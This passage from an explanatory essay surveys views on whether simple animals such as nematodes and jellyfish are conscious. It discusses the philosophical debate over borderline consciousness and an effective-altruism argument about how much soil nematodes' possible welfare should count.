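In all three surveys, most respondents attributed consciousness to fish, but no survey found a majority for any simpler animal. Philosophers in 2020 were almost evenly split on flies, with 35% accepting that some are conscious and 38% rejecting it. For worms, 47% rejected it, still short of a majority, but about 80% rejected it for plants.

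None of these surveys asked about jellyfish or bacteria, and "worms" could mean earthworms, which have far more neurons than nematodes. The 2025 survey had no "agnostic" option for this question, so a respondent who left "worms" unticked might have meant "no" or "I don't know".

Animal behaviour researchers seem more willing to attribute consciousness, but their answers are hard to compare. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 of them. 51% attributed consciousness to at least some insects, and 52% to at least some of the remaining invertebrates, a category that excluded octopuses and their relatives but could include anything from crabs to jellyfish. The survey defined consciousness as awareness of one's own existence, which is more demanding than having experiences. On average, respondents attributed consciousness less widely in the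 groups they felt less sure about. Zipple and colleagues take this to mean that respondents assumed consciousness was absent when they were unsure, as they would under a sceptical default.

Researchers agree more widely when the question is only whether consciousness is a realistic possibility. According to *Phenomenal interface theory*, the New York Declaration covers all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at least insects, decapod crustaceans such as crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses. The Debrief reported that nearly 600 scientists and philosophers had signed it by May 2026. Someone could sign it and still think that flies are probably not conscious. The declaration neither names nor excludes nematodes and jellyfish.

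The case for including insects rests on a large and varied body of research. In one study behind the declaration, bumblebees rolled small wooden balls for no reward, apparently in play, according to Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024). *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence of emotion, attention, prediction and active sleep, but concludes that there is no formal certainty that insects are conscious. There is much less behavioural evidence of this kind for nematodes and jellyfish, and plants and single cells also lack neurons.

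Belief that worms and plants are conscious appears to be growing anyway. Among respondents from the association's conferences, the share who thought some worms were conscious rose from 26% in 2018–19 to 46% in 2025. The share for plants was 24% in 2025, compared with 8% for trees in the earlier survey. Only 153 of the 775 people registered for the 2025 conference responded, so part of the change may reflect who chose to answer. New evidence about worms is also unlikely to explain most of it, since worms have still not passed the kinds of learning test most closely linked to awareness in people.

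People's preferred theories also don't fully explain how they answered. In 2025, 39% of respondents called global workspace theory promising, more than any other theory, but as it stands that theory doesn't settle whether flies or worms are conscious. Many of its supporters must have relied on something else, such as an animal's behaviour or their own sense of how common consciousness is. This is roughly what we would expect from Schwitzgebel's argument.

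## Unknown or indefinite: is there always a fact of the matter?

The question of whether a worm is conscious has two possible answers besides "yes", "no" and "I don't know". The worm might be only slightly conscious, or it might be a borderline case of consciousness, as a man with thinning hair might be a borderline case of baldness. People often confuse these two answers, although different things would make them true.

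### Unknown, faint and borderline

The statement that nobody knows whether a box jellyfish is conscious is about people's evidence, and it could be true whether the jellyfish has vivid experiences or none. Calling the jellyfish slightly conscious implies that it has some experience. Calling it a borderline case of consciousness means that neither "yes" nor "no" is definitely correct.

Faint consciousness is different from borderline consciousness. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) compares consciousness to money: a sea anemone has $1.50 worth, perhaps a barely felt impulse to pull away from something harmful, while a person is a millionaire. Someone with $1.50 definitely has money, so the anemone in this example would be definitely, if faintly, conscious. A borderline case would be more like someone whose last dollar is already on its way to a creditor, who neither clearly has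 money nor clearly lacks it.

The philosopher Andrew Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that whether one creature can be more conscious than another depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but that most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, add that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard adjective, like "wet". One towel can be wetter than another, but any water at all makes a towel wet. "Tall" works differently, since everyone has some height but not everyone is tall. If "conscious" is like "wet", a creature with the dimmest possible experience is still definitely conscious.

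That leaves open whether there are borderline cases at the very bottom of the scale. When only a few water molecules cling to the fibres of a drying towel, there may be no definite answer to whether it still has water on it. Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, distinguishes two things people might mean when they say a conscious creature has the lights on inside. They might mean the light, which is whatever makes the creature feel some way at all, or the room it illuminates, which is what the creature's experience is like. The light can be on even if the creature's experience is very simple. The dispute about borderline cases is over whether the light must always be either on or off.

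Experiences can also be definite when their contents aren't. A person who imagines a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles is still definitely imagining something. Similarly, Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, denies that consciousness has borderline cases but accepts that pain does, because it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. A worm might definitely have experiences and still be a borderline case of a creature with unpleasant ones, so even someone who is sure that consciousness has no borderline cases could think that sentience does.

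### Four possible answers

Schwitzgebel argues for borderline consciousness by eliminating the alternatives. He starts with four possible answers to the question of what is conscious:

1. Nothing is.
2. Everything is, down to single electrons.
3. Some things are and others aren't, with a sharp line between them.
4. Some things definitely are, some definitely aren't, and others are borderline cases.

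One of these must be true, because any boundary between conscious and non-conscious things is either sharp or not.

Philosophers who say that nothing is conscious usually mean that nothing fits a picture of consciousness as immaterial or as something people can't be wrong about. They still need a word for what is present when someone feels a pinch and absent when their brain keeps them balanced without their noticing. Schwitzgebel asks them to take his question as being about that property, so they have to say whether it has a sharp boundary.

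Panpsychists, who think everything is conscious, have a similar problem. They need to say whether two conscious electrons together make a third conscious thing. Three particles can form seven groups, counting each particle alone as one. For the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe, the number of possible groups has more than 10⁷⁹ digits. Panpsychists can avoid the problem by accepting that every group is conscious, but most would rather say that only some groups form a conscious subject. They then have to say whether a jellyfish is such a group, and whether there are borderline cases.

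That leaves a sharp line or borderline cases. Schwitzgebel expects borderline cases mainly because consciousness seems to have a graded basis. Baldness depends on how much hair a man has, and no single hair makes the difference. Most scientific theories likewise tie consciousness to things that can vary by small amounts. In a global workspace, information can reach more or fewer systems, for a longer or shorter time. An animal's learning can be more or less open-ended, and its model of its own body moving through space can be more or less stable. These theories give no reason to draw the line at one exact amount.

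A graded basis doesn't guarantee borderline cases, though. Water cools gradually and then suddenly freezes, and consciousness might appear just as suddenly once a brain passes some threshold. Schwitzgebel points out that even freezing takes time, so there are moments when the water is only partly ice. He also poses a dilemma for this view. If many properties changed together, as they do when water freezes, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change abruptly at the moment consciousness appeared. But people pass through intermediate states as they go under anaesthetic, animals differ in their abilities by many small steps, and nobody has found a moment when everything changes at once in a fetus or an infant. If consciousness instead switched on while everything else stayed nearly the same, it would make hardly any difference to what a creature does, and the usual evidence for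 it would be a poor guide to when it is present.

This is a strong argument against a large jump, but the jump might be tiny. The first conscious creature might have had only a speck of experience, which Schwitzgebel calls a luminous penny, and in that case we shouldn't expect much else to have changed. His reply draws on the same reasoning as the case for snail consciousness. It would be odd for an animal with rich senses to have so little experience, and looking for a simpler candidate soon leads to systems as simple as a thermostat.

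This reply is weaker, because a worm might respond to many chemicals but feel only faint hunger, just as people don't experience everything they sense. At least one theory, integrated information theory, also draws a sharp line in a graded quantity, because a system's score is either exactly zero or above it. Schwitzgebel's argument makes a sharp line unlikely on most current theories, but it doesn't exclude one.

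### The case for a sharp edge

Much of the resistance to borderline consciousness comes from the difficulty of imagining it. When people try to imagine a snail's half-experience, they imagine either an experience or a blank. Michael Tye thinks the best explanation is that consciousness is sharp. Schwitzgebel replies that the task is incoherent, because there is nothing definite that it would be like to be in a borderline state. Someone looking through a filter that showed only definitely bald people wouldn't see any borderline cases, even if there were some. David Papineau offers another explanation in a review of Tye's 2021 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. According to Thomas Nagel, people imagine an experience from the inside by putting themselves into a state that resembles it. A state that resembled a borderline experience would presumably be borderline too, so the attempt could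 only be a borderline success. Given these replies, the difficulty of imagining borderline consciousness seems to be weak evidence against it, though neither reply is evidence that it exists.

Another argument for sharpness concerns what it takes for a concept to be vague. Antony (2008), in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, sets out four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argues that consciousness fails some of them. To understand that baldness is vague, a person must be able to picture a line of men with gradually less hair. Antony asks what could vary gradually along a line from non-conscious states to conscious ones. It can't be having a point of view, because anything with a point of view in this sense is already conscious. It can't be a feature of the brain either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness is neutral about whether consciousness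 is physical.

Schwitzgebel answers that people can use a concept successfully without fully understanding its borderline cases. In 1500 people might have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold and that a sharp line separated living things from the rest of nature, but the truth turned out to be closer to the reverse. Antony accepts that the concept of consciousness could also change as people learn more, so his argument may apply only to the current concept.

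Simon's argument is more ambitious. It has three steps:

1. Whenever something is a borderline case, some description of it can show a competent speaker why. In a room of European men, for example, being 5 feet 10 inches tall shows why a man is a borderline case of "tall".
2. No purely physical description can do this for consciousness. However complete the description of a jellyfish, it is still conceivable that a creature fitting it feels nothing at all. Philosophers call a physical duplicate of a conscious creature that lacks experience a zombie.
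3. Descriptions of experience don't do it either. Someone listening to a fading tone reaches a point where they aren't sure whether they hear it, but there might still be an exact moment when they stopped hearing it.

It follows that consciousness has no borderline cases. The argument requires only that zombies be conceivable, which many people accept even if they think zombies are impossible. Simon makes an exception for concepts that nobody has developed yet. If people came to understand the inner nature of matter, for instance, they might be able to describe borderline cases they can't describe now.

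The exception weakens the argument by making step 1 much less useful for working out what exists. A biologist in 1750 who read a description of a virus wouldn't have seen why viruses are a borderline case of life, and would have been wrong to conclude that life has a sharp boundary. If there may similarly be something about consciousness that nobody yet understands, the lack of a revealing description is only modest evidence that consciousness has no borderline cases.

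Sharpness would also mean that the leading theories are at best approximately correct, because they all describe consciousness in vague terms.

The philosopher Philip Goff used a related problem to argue for panpsychism. His argument targets dualists who think consciousness is a non-physical property, tied to brains by laws of nature, and that having an experience reveals what consciousness is. Many philosophers also think vagueness comes from language. On this view, a word is vague if people have never settled on one of several possible precise meanings. If "conscious" were vague in this way, someone who fully understood consciousness should be able to work out the word's possible precise meanings just by thinking, but nobody can. Goff concluded that, for these dualists, consciousness can't be vague. Perkins, in a dissertation on vagueness and the mind, also argues that strong forms of dualism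 leave no room for borderline consciousness.

If consciousness has a sharp boundary, and some animals and objects are conscious while others aren't, the laws linking consciousness to matter must be extraordinarily precise. Nudging one particle in a jellyfish might make it conscious. Goff finds such precision deeply implausible. Panpsychism avoids it by holding that everything is conscious, but we could still ask whether nudging a particle could turn a collection of tiny subjects into one jellyfish that feels something as a whole. Both assumptions that lead to a sharp boundary are also open to doubt. Schwitzgebel notes that someone can know that gold is the element with 79 protons and still not know what to say about every odd arrangement of protons.

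Tye tries to combine a sharp element of consciousness with a vague one. According to Schwitzgebel's *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye had earlier defended the view that consciousness is vague, but not in detail. In his 2021 book, Tye distinguishes ordinary consciousness from consciousness*, a basic form of experience with no content, which he attributes to the smallest particles of matter. He thinks a particle definitely has it, while a larger system has it only if its parts form representations that are "poised" to guide action and thought, as they do in people but not in rocks or trees. He compares this to a play, which may not be elegant as a whole even if every act is.

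Schwitzgebel reads this as allowing borderline cases of consciousness, since it can be vague whether an animal's parts have the right arrangement. Papineau raises the same point as an objection. If it can be vague whether a worm's representations are poised to guide its behaviour, any exact point at which consciousness* passes from the particles to the worm would be arbitrary. Tye rejects standard physicalism because it would need an arbitrary line of this kind, but his own theory adds a new property to every electron and still doesn't explain where the line is.

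### Two kinds of vagueness, and a hidden boundary

Papineau thinks Tye should have given up the assumption that consciousness is sharp, with no borderline cases. Many people in the nineteenth century would have said the same of life, because they thought a living thing had a vital force and a dead one didn't. Biologists no longer believe in vital forces, and they are happy to treat viruses as borderline. Papineau suggests that the conviction that consciousness must be sharp may be left over from the idea that it is something added to the physical world. Tye objects that giving up this idea would mean that nobody had ever felt anything, which is absurd. But biologists gave up vital forces as an explanation of life without concluding that nothing had ever been alive.

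The vagueness Papineau has in mind also differs from that of "bald". His example is a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything with that look and use, but not if it meant only a substance from whales. Nobody had ever needed to decide which it meant. Papineau thinks "conscious" may be similar. In people, a certain physical brain state might always accompany a certain pattern of information processing, and the word might never have been tied to one rather than the other. A software copy of a person could have the processing without the brain state, so there might be no definite answer to whether it was conscious.

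Schwitzgebel doubts this. He thinks conscious experiences share one obvious property, and that only its edges are vague. But the two views can be combined, since each of the properties Papineau has in mind could have vague edges. Papineau's kind of vagueness seems especially relevant to *C. elegans*, which has distinct sleeping and waking states but apparently no detailed sensory maps.

Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, proposes a practical response. Biologists have several competing definitions of a species, and different groups use whichever suits their research. Chin argues that consciousness researchers could do the same if they found several overlapping properties in the creatures they study. One group might then count an octopus as conscious and another might not. David Chalmers has objected to this sort of proposal because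 nobody can define a mouse's experience into or out of existence. That is true, but if Papineau is right, the word "conscious" never referred to a single property. A definition would then help researchers communicate, but it still wouldn't reveal a hidden fact about the octopus, and people who wanted to know whether it can suffer might reasonably feel that their question hadn't been answered.

Geoffrey Hall defends vague consciousness using the logic of knowledge. According to Papineau's review, Hall explores how vagueness in consciousness could prevent anyone from definitely knowing about its borderline cases. For instance, someone can know that a jellyfish is conscious only if it is conscious. If it is vague whether the jellyfish is conscious, it may also be vague whether anyone knows that it is. On this account, Antony and Simon are right that nobody can point to a clear example of borderline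 consciousness, but we should expect this if such cases exist.

Epistemicists deny that there are indefinite cases. They think every vague word has an exact boundary, which people can't know. On their view, there is a particular number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. The way people use the word "bald" fixes that number, but too intricately for anyone to work out what it is. Likewise, whenever a creature seems to be a borderline case of consciousness, there is a fact that we don't know. A jellyfish is either conscious or not, though there might be no experiment that could show which.

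That differs from the sharp line Schwitzgebel rejects, which would mark a real break in nature where consciousness suddenly appears. An epistemicist can accept that nothing special happens at the boundary, just as nothing special happens at the exact shade where green ends. Schwitzgebel invites epistemicists to restate his question as whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like an electron's being in the lowest orbital of an atom, which has a natural edge. He thinks it is more like "green".

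### From bacterium to bee

Philosophers test vague words with a sorites series, a long row of cases in which each differs very slightly from the next. Suppose consciousness depends on how widely an organism shares information among its parts, and researchers can score this on a scale. In this example, which uses invented scores, if there is a sharp line between creatures that are conscious and those that aren't, it falls at exactly 75. If there is no sharp line, creatures scoring less than about 40 definitely aren't conscious, those scoring more than about 400 definitely are, and those in between are indefinite cases.

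| Organism | Score | Sharp line at 75 | Borderline cases | Epistemicism | Everything is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 1 | No | Definitely not | No | Yes |
| *Stentor* | 3 | No | Definitely not | No | Yes |
| Plant | 5 | No | Definitely not | No | Yes |
| *Hydra* | 20 | No | Definitely not | No | Yes |
| Box jellyfish | 60 | No | Neither | Yes or no, but nobody can know which | Yes |
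| Nematode | 90 | Yes | Neither | Yes or no, but nobody can know which | Yes |
| Bee | 700 | Yes | Definitely | Yes | Yes |

Now imagine creatures at every score in between. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. A creature that scores 1 isn't conscious.
2. If a creature isn't conscious, a creature that scores one point more isn't conscious either.
3. So a creature that scores 700 isn't conscious.

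Panpsychists reject the first claim. People who think nothing is conscious accept the conclusion, which must then apply to them too. Those who believe in a sharp line think the second claim fails exactly once, between scores of 74 and 75. Epistemicists also think it fails exactly once, at a score nobody can identify, though if the jellyfish is conscious then the nematode must be as well. Defenders of borderline cases typically deny that the second claim holds at every step, but don't think it definitely fails at any particular step. They usually add that the borderline zone has fuzzy edges, so there is no first borderline creature after *Hydra*, just as there is no first conscious one.

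On Tye's view, every particle of every organism in the table has consciousness*, but the organisms follow much the same pattern as in the borderline column. Describing the kind of vagueness Papineau illustrates with whale oil takes two scores for each organism. If the nematode scored high on one and low on the other, a single scale couldn't show what was unsettled about it.

The seven real organisms don't form a sorites series, because the gaps between them are enormous and they are on different branches of the tree of life. A bee's ancestors come much closer to forming one. A living bee had a mother, who had a mother, and so on back to a single-celled organism, with hardly any difference between one generation and the next. If the bee is conscious and that cell wasn't, a sharp line would mean that at some point a mother who never felt anything had a daughter who did. A large jump of this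 kind is very hard to believe, but a tiny one is less so, since a mutation is a discrete change and could in principle have produced the first faint experience. On the theory that every cell is sentient, the line comes before the whole series, but the same problem then arises for the chemistry from which the first cells formed.

The number of subjects might be indefinite too, a possibility Schwitzgebel and Nelson examine in *Counting Subjects* (2025). Even if a box jellyfish, with its four rhopalia, definitely had experiences, there might be no fact of the matter about whether it contains one subject or four.

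Chalmers imagined a related series of cases, replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If chips couldn't support experience, it would either vanish at one particular replacement or fade away while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both implausible and concluded that the person would stay conscious throughout. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies that the conclusion doesn't follow if consciousness is vague at its boundaries and the brain activity behind it has a particular kind of holistic structure. So whether consciousness can be vague also affects how confident anyone should be that a perfect software copy of a conscious animal would be conscious.

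### Telling ignorance from vagueness

If scientists knew every physical fact about the box jellyfish, including the state of every neuron in its rhopalia, and also knew the correct theory of consciousness, anything still unsettled about its sentience couldn't be due to missing data about the jellyfish or doubt about the theory.

A future theory of consciousness might leave no indefinite cases. It might base consciousness on a sudden change in how neurons work together, and that change might happen in nematodes but not in jellyfish. Or it might require some quantity to be above zero, and the jellyfish's might be zero. In either case, today's uncertainty about jellyfish would be ignorance of a definite fact.

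Alternatively, the theory might only require "enough" sharing of information. In Schwitzgebel's example, information in a global workspace of size X is definitely conscious, and information in one of size X − 1000 definitely isn't. However closely scientists studied brains with workspaces of size X − 360 and X − 742, they would learn what those brains could do but not whether the workspaces were big enough, because the theory doesn't specify an exact size. We should expect this if consciousness is vague.

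Epistemicists would expect the same thing, and no experiment could prove them wrong. They and the defenders of borderline cases would agree about every workspace, and disagree only about whether the word "conscious" has an exact boundary that nobody can find. The choice between them depends on logic and language, and should be the same for "conscious" as for "bald".

If dualists are right, two people could know every physical fact about the jellyfish and still wonder whether it felt anything, because the physical facts wouldn't settle the matter. They would be ignorant of a further fact. An unanswered question at the end of physical research would therefore indicate vagueness only if the physical facts, together with the correct theory, are all there is to know. The thought experiment distinguishes the possibilities, but people who disagree about the nature of consciousness will disagree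 about which one to expect.

Research on people may offer some clues. Most people consciously see an image that appears for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it. At 30 milliseconds they usually don't, although the image may still influence what they do. In between, they are often unsure whether they saw anything, and Schwitzgebel cites studies in which their responses and brain activity were sometimes intermediate too. Some of these intermediate cases might be borderline experiences, but they might instead be faint experiences or, as Simon would say, cases with an exact cut-off that people can't detect.

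Researchers could learn more by adapting Birch's masking test to shorten the time the image is shown in very small steps. If all the abilities they tracked disappeared at the same duration, that would be evidence of a sudden transition and a reason to look for a similar one in bees. If the abilities disappeared one by one, consciousness would seem more likely to have a graded basis. Neither result would be conclusive, because an exact boundary could still exist among gradual changes.

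People disagree about whether *C. elegans* is sentient largely because they accept different theories, start from different beliefs about how common consciousness is, and lack important data. They could disagree in all these ways even if the question had a definite answer, so the present disagreement about worms and jellyfish is not evidence that it lacks one. Geologists once disagreed about whether continents move, although that question had a definite answer.

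Researchers can name experiments that would change their minds about whether worms are sentient, such as a fair test of trace conditioning. Vagueness usually isn't like this. When two people know exactly how much hair a man has and agree that he is a borderline case of baldness, they don't look for more evidence to settle the question. Chin describes octopuses, fish and frogs as borderline conscious because people hesitate over how to classify them, but adds that this doesn't imply that there is no fact of the matter. In this sense "borderline" describes people's hesitation, which better evidence could remove.

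Ignorance and vagueness can also occur together. Schwitzgebel thinks borderline cases probably exist somewhere, but he doesn't claim to know where. The borderline zone might include only jellyfish and their relatives, or extend from jellyfish to lizards, or be confined to mammals and birds if consciousness requires sophisticated self-awareness. A nematode definitely isn't conscious if the zone is confined to mammals and birds, but it definitely is if consciousness needs only a little integrated information. So even someone convinced that consciousness is vague should be unsure whether the nematode is a borderline case, and settling that will take the same research as settling whether it is conscious.

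## Acting under uncertainty: the case of soil nematodes

A farmer who ploughs a hectare of grassland disturbs billions of nematodes. If they feel even a little, the combined effect on them might matter a great deal. In 2025 and 2026, people who compare ways of helping animals argued at length about whether to include nematodes in their comparisons.

### How many worms, and how much they might count

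Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019), in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, counted the nematodes in 6,759 soil samples from every continent. They found a median of 2,329 per 100 grams of dry soil from tundra, but only 81 from hot deserts. To estimate numbers in unsampled places, they trained a model on 73 maps of climate, soil, vegetation and similar features. They estimate that the top 15 centimetres or so of the world's soil contains 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, plus or minus about 15%. *Nematodes uncovered* puts this at 60 billion per person.

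The model explained only 43% of the variation in samples held back from its training, and it can't predict numbers at a particular spot. It also leaves out deeper soil and the sea. Even so, the number of worms is much better known than anything else in the calculation that follows:

expected total = number of worms × probability that they are sentient × welfare weight

The welfare weight is how much a worm's life could go well or badly compared with a person's, if worms are sentient. The table starts from two invented numbers, a 1% probability of sentience and a weight of one millionth, and compares the worms' total with 8 billion people.

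| Change to the starting guesses | Total, in human equivalents | Compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 trillion | 550 times |
| A thousand times fewer worms | 4.4 billion | About half |
| Probability a thousand times lower | 4.4 billion | About half |
| Weight a thousand times lower | 4.4 billion | About half |
| Weight a thousand times higher | 4.4 quadrillion | 550,000 times |
| Probability and weight both a thousand times lower | 4.4 million | About 1/1,800 |

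The probability can't rise a thousandfold, since that would take it past 100%. Even certainty would multiply the total only by 100.

The weight is uncertain by far more than a factor of a thousand. Suppose an animal's weight is its neuron count as a fraction of a person's, raised to some power. Vasco Grilo (2026), in *Chicken welfare reforms may impact soil ants and termites*, points out that raising the power from 0 to 2 reduces a shrimp's weight from equal to a person's to a trillionth of it. The range is even wider for a nematode, which has 302 neurons to a person's roughly 86 billion. If the probability of sentience stays at 1%, the world's soil nematodes together count for 550 million times as much as humanity when the power is 0, about twice as much when it is 1, and about as much as 54 people when it is 2.

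The total also doesn't show whether the worms' lives are good or bad, or whether anyone could improve them.

### The argument over soil animals

Many of the charities and evaluators that compare animal welfare projects use Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much different species can suffer or enjoy life. In *Debate*, a July post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, Grilo (2025) argued that organisations using these estimates should also consider soil nematodes, mites and springtails (tiny relatives of insects), or explain why they don't.

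The argument depends on land use. Saving a person's life increases the demand for food, and so for farmland. Grilo thought that farmland held fewer soil animals than the land it usually replaced, and that soil animals' lives were probably more bad than good. On those assumptions, more farmland means less suffering. Grilo calculated that campaigns to eat less meat do harm, while campaigns to get hens out of cages help soil animals 28 times as much as they help chickens. By the same calculations, the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends for saving human lives affect soil animals 87,600 times as much as they affect people.

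Critics first questioned the probabilities. Rethink Priorities had once estimated a 6.8% chance that *C. elegans* is sentient. Laura Duffy, who worked on that figure, replied to Grilo that it came largely from her "off-the-cuff" decision to read "probably not sentient" as 10–35%. The other people whose views informed it had given less than 1% or 2%, and evidence about the worm's traits had hardly changed the result. She now thinks the probability is much closer to zero. Her colleague Bob Fischer said they had left nematodes out of the main project because the method wasn't robust for such simple animals.

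Grilo asked why the method should work for silkworms, which had scored 8.2%, but not for nematodes. Duffy answered that Fischer had regarded adult insects as the limit and had included young ones only to see what the model implied. Grilo had a stronger reply to an example that Fischer gave only to show that the method doesn't guarantee high numbers. The example started from a 0.5% chance of sentience and gave nematodes an overall weight of 0.00027. That was still about 42 times Grilo's own estimate, which was already enough to make nematodes dominate. So lowering the probability of sentience to 0.5% doesn't defeat the argument. The bigger problem is that nobody has a tested way of turning a worm's behaviour into a welfare weight.

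It is also unclear whether these lives are good or bad. Nick Laing, another participant, thought that if nematodes feel anything, their lives are probably good, because they mostly live without the constant stress that deer or mice may be under. Grilo put the chance that their lives are bad at only 58.7%. That figure relied on a guess from Google's Gemini model, and a reader who put the same question to ChatGPT got a guess that the lives were good.

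Grilo replied that not knowing whether an effect is good or bad is no reason to ignore it. Suppose a project will certainly do 1 unit of good for farmed animals. It also has a 30% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm to nematodes, a 20% chance of doing them 1,000 units of good, and otherwise hardly affects them. On average it does 100 units of harm to nematodes, far more than the 1 unit of good it does for farmed animals.

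The arithmetic is right, but it depends on exact probabilities. Michael St Jules suggested that someone who is clueless about the effects could use a range of probabilities instead. Suppose the chance that nematodes' lives are bad is anywhere from 40% to 70%, and removing some worms would do 1,000 units of good if their lives are bad and 1,000 of harm if they are good. The average result is then anywhere from 200 units of harm to 400 of good, which doesn't favour either removing the worms or leaving them. St Jules added that this is different from assuming the effect is zero.

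It is also uncertain whether farming increases or decreases the number of nematodes. A comment on Nematode Lover's *If you care about nematodes* notes that agriculture might increase soil nematode populations, as Grilo had also pointed out. If there is a 60% chance (an invented figure) that more farmland means fewer nematodes, and an independent 58.7% chance that their lives are bad, the chance that more farmland is good for nematodes is about 52%.

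Other critics compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for someone's wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, they can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile on average. The disagreement is also partly about the probability itself. Laing put the chance that nematodes are sentient below 1 in 10,000 and thought that too small to act on, but said that 7% would be different.

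Grilo pointed out that people wear seat belts although the chance of dying in a crash is only about 3 in a billion per kilometre. But across millions of journeys, seat belts are almost certain to save some lives. Nematodes are much more alike than journeys are, so if *C. elegans* feels nothing, most other soil nematodes probably don't either, and an enormous effort on their behalf would help nobody. Michael Dickens made a better point for Grilo's side. Two common reasons for refusing Pascal's mugger are that giving in to threats encourages more of them, and that an outlandish threat is evidence of a lie. Neither applies to nematodes, because the case for helping them doesn't depend on anyone's threat or promise.

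Fischer and Duffy reject simply multiplying and adding in this way. Grilo answered that even someone who gives that approach only 10% weight should let nematodes dominate, because the numbers are so large. Duffy replied that this recreates the mugging at the level of weighing theories, since a theory she thinks is probably wrong would still determine every decision.

Matt Ball (2025) rejects adding up suffering across individuals. He thinks the individual who suffers most matters most, and that no number of individuals who suffer less can outweigh them. This blocks the nematode argument, but it also means that one person's agony outweighs slightly milder agony in a million others, which is hard to accept.

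In *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) objects that the same reasoning extends beyond nematodes. If every group of neurons in a brain might be a separate subject, a single elephant could matter more than all of humanity, because it has about three times as many neurons as a person and so vastly more possible groups. If some religion might be right about hell, saving people from it could outweigh everything else. Grilo accepts part of this and suspects that effects on microorganisms matter too. Someone who takes the reasoning that far will end up worrying about bacteria, although there is much less evidence of sentience in bacteria than in worms.

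A commenter on *Should I have been asked to stop posting about soil animals* called a focus on nematodes absurd and said it would make people less willing to consider more reasonable ideas about animal welfare. Grilo replied that being unpopular doesn't make a concern wrong. Nematode Lover, who thinks the worms deserve moral consideration, argued that even people who want fewer of them shouldn't defend factory farming, because construction might remove more worms with less cruelty. Grilo calculated that a dollar spent on beef changes the use of about 50,000 times as much land as a dollar spent on construction.

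According to the EA Forum's *Soil invertebrates*, a summary last edited in April 2026, Grilo now recommends research on how to improve these animals' lives, rather than making whichever land-use change looks best on current numbers.

### Precautions that need evidence

Birch also asks for research on nematodes, which he classes as investigation priorities, but that classification does not depend on how many there are. Under his framework, the duty to consider precautions applies only to sentience candidates, for which there is enough evidence to guide those precautions. Nobody yet knows whether nematodes would be better off in ploughed or unploughed fields, so a rule meant to protect them could just as easily harm them.

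Even for sentience candidates, Birch wants precautions to be proportionate. He would have panels of ordinary citizens ask whether a measure is acceptable in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. He doubts that a panel would ban driving or pesticides to protect insects. A panel would be even less likely to reorganise farming around nematodes.

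Birch would require companies that want to farm investigation priorities to get a licence, follow a code of good practice and pay for any research needed to write the code. He wants industry to pay partly because companies could otherwise benefit from keeping everyone ignorant about whether their animals suffer. Applied to nematodes, these rules could cover companies that breed them to sell as pest control. No company is responsible for the nematodes living wild in the soil, so governments or charities would have to fund research on those.

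Birch does not propose protecting plants and microbes or making them research priorities. He does not object to speculation about plant or bacterial sentience, but he thinks it would be a mistake to base serious practical decisions on it, because there is no evidence of such sentience comparable to the evidence for octopuses.

Under Birch's approach, the very large number of nematodes cannot make up for very weak evidence that they are sentient. The drawback is that if they are sentient, an enormous amount of suffering could go unaddressed while researchers look for better evidence. That risk seems reasonable while nobody knows which actions would reduce the suffering, but it would be harder to defend if researchers found a cheap change to farming that was clearly better for the worms.

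### What the law protects

The main laws on animal welfare and animal experiments in Britain, the European Union and the United States don't protect nematodes, jellyfish, plants or microbes from suffering. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and other decapods. It created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered these animals' welfare when making policy. Without a new act, ministers can add other invertebrates, such as nematodes or jellyfish, but not plants or bacteria.

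The European Union's 2010 directive on animal experiments covers vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. The US Animal Welfare Act covers only some warm-blooded animals. A British laboratory needs a licence to give a mouse painful shocks, but it can shock, starve or dry out nematodes without one. Switzerland's constitution requires lawmakers regulating gene technology to respect the dignity of living beings, including plants, whether or not plants feel anything.

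Research policy treats *C. elegans* as a way to spare other animals. In 1959 William Russell and Rex Burch proposed replacing conscious vertebrates in experiments with "non-sentient material", which for them included plants and microorganisms. Britain's national centre for reducing animal use classes nematodes and fruit flies as partial replacements, on the grounds that scientists don't currently consider them capable of suffering. This classification is harder to defend for adult fruit flies, since Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates.

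Replacing mice with worms could make sense even if worms might be sentient. Suppose an experiment could use either 50 mice or 100,000 nematodes, and would treat each animal equally badly. Using worms would be worse only if each one, after allowing for the chance that it feels nothing, counted for more than 1/2,000 of a mouse. Many people would put a worm's weight far below that, but the comparison depends on the number of worms, which a rule that worms don't count would ignore.

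### Weighing a borderline creature

All of this assumes that there is a fact about whether nematodes are sentient, but there is no such fact if they are borderline cases.

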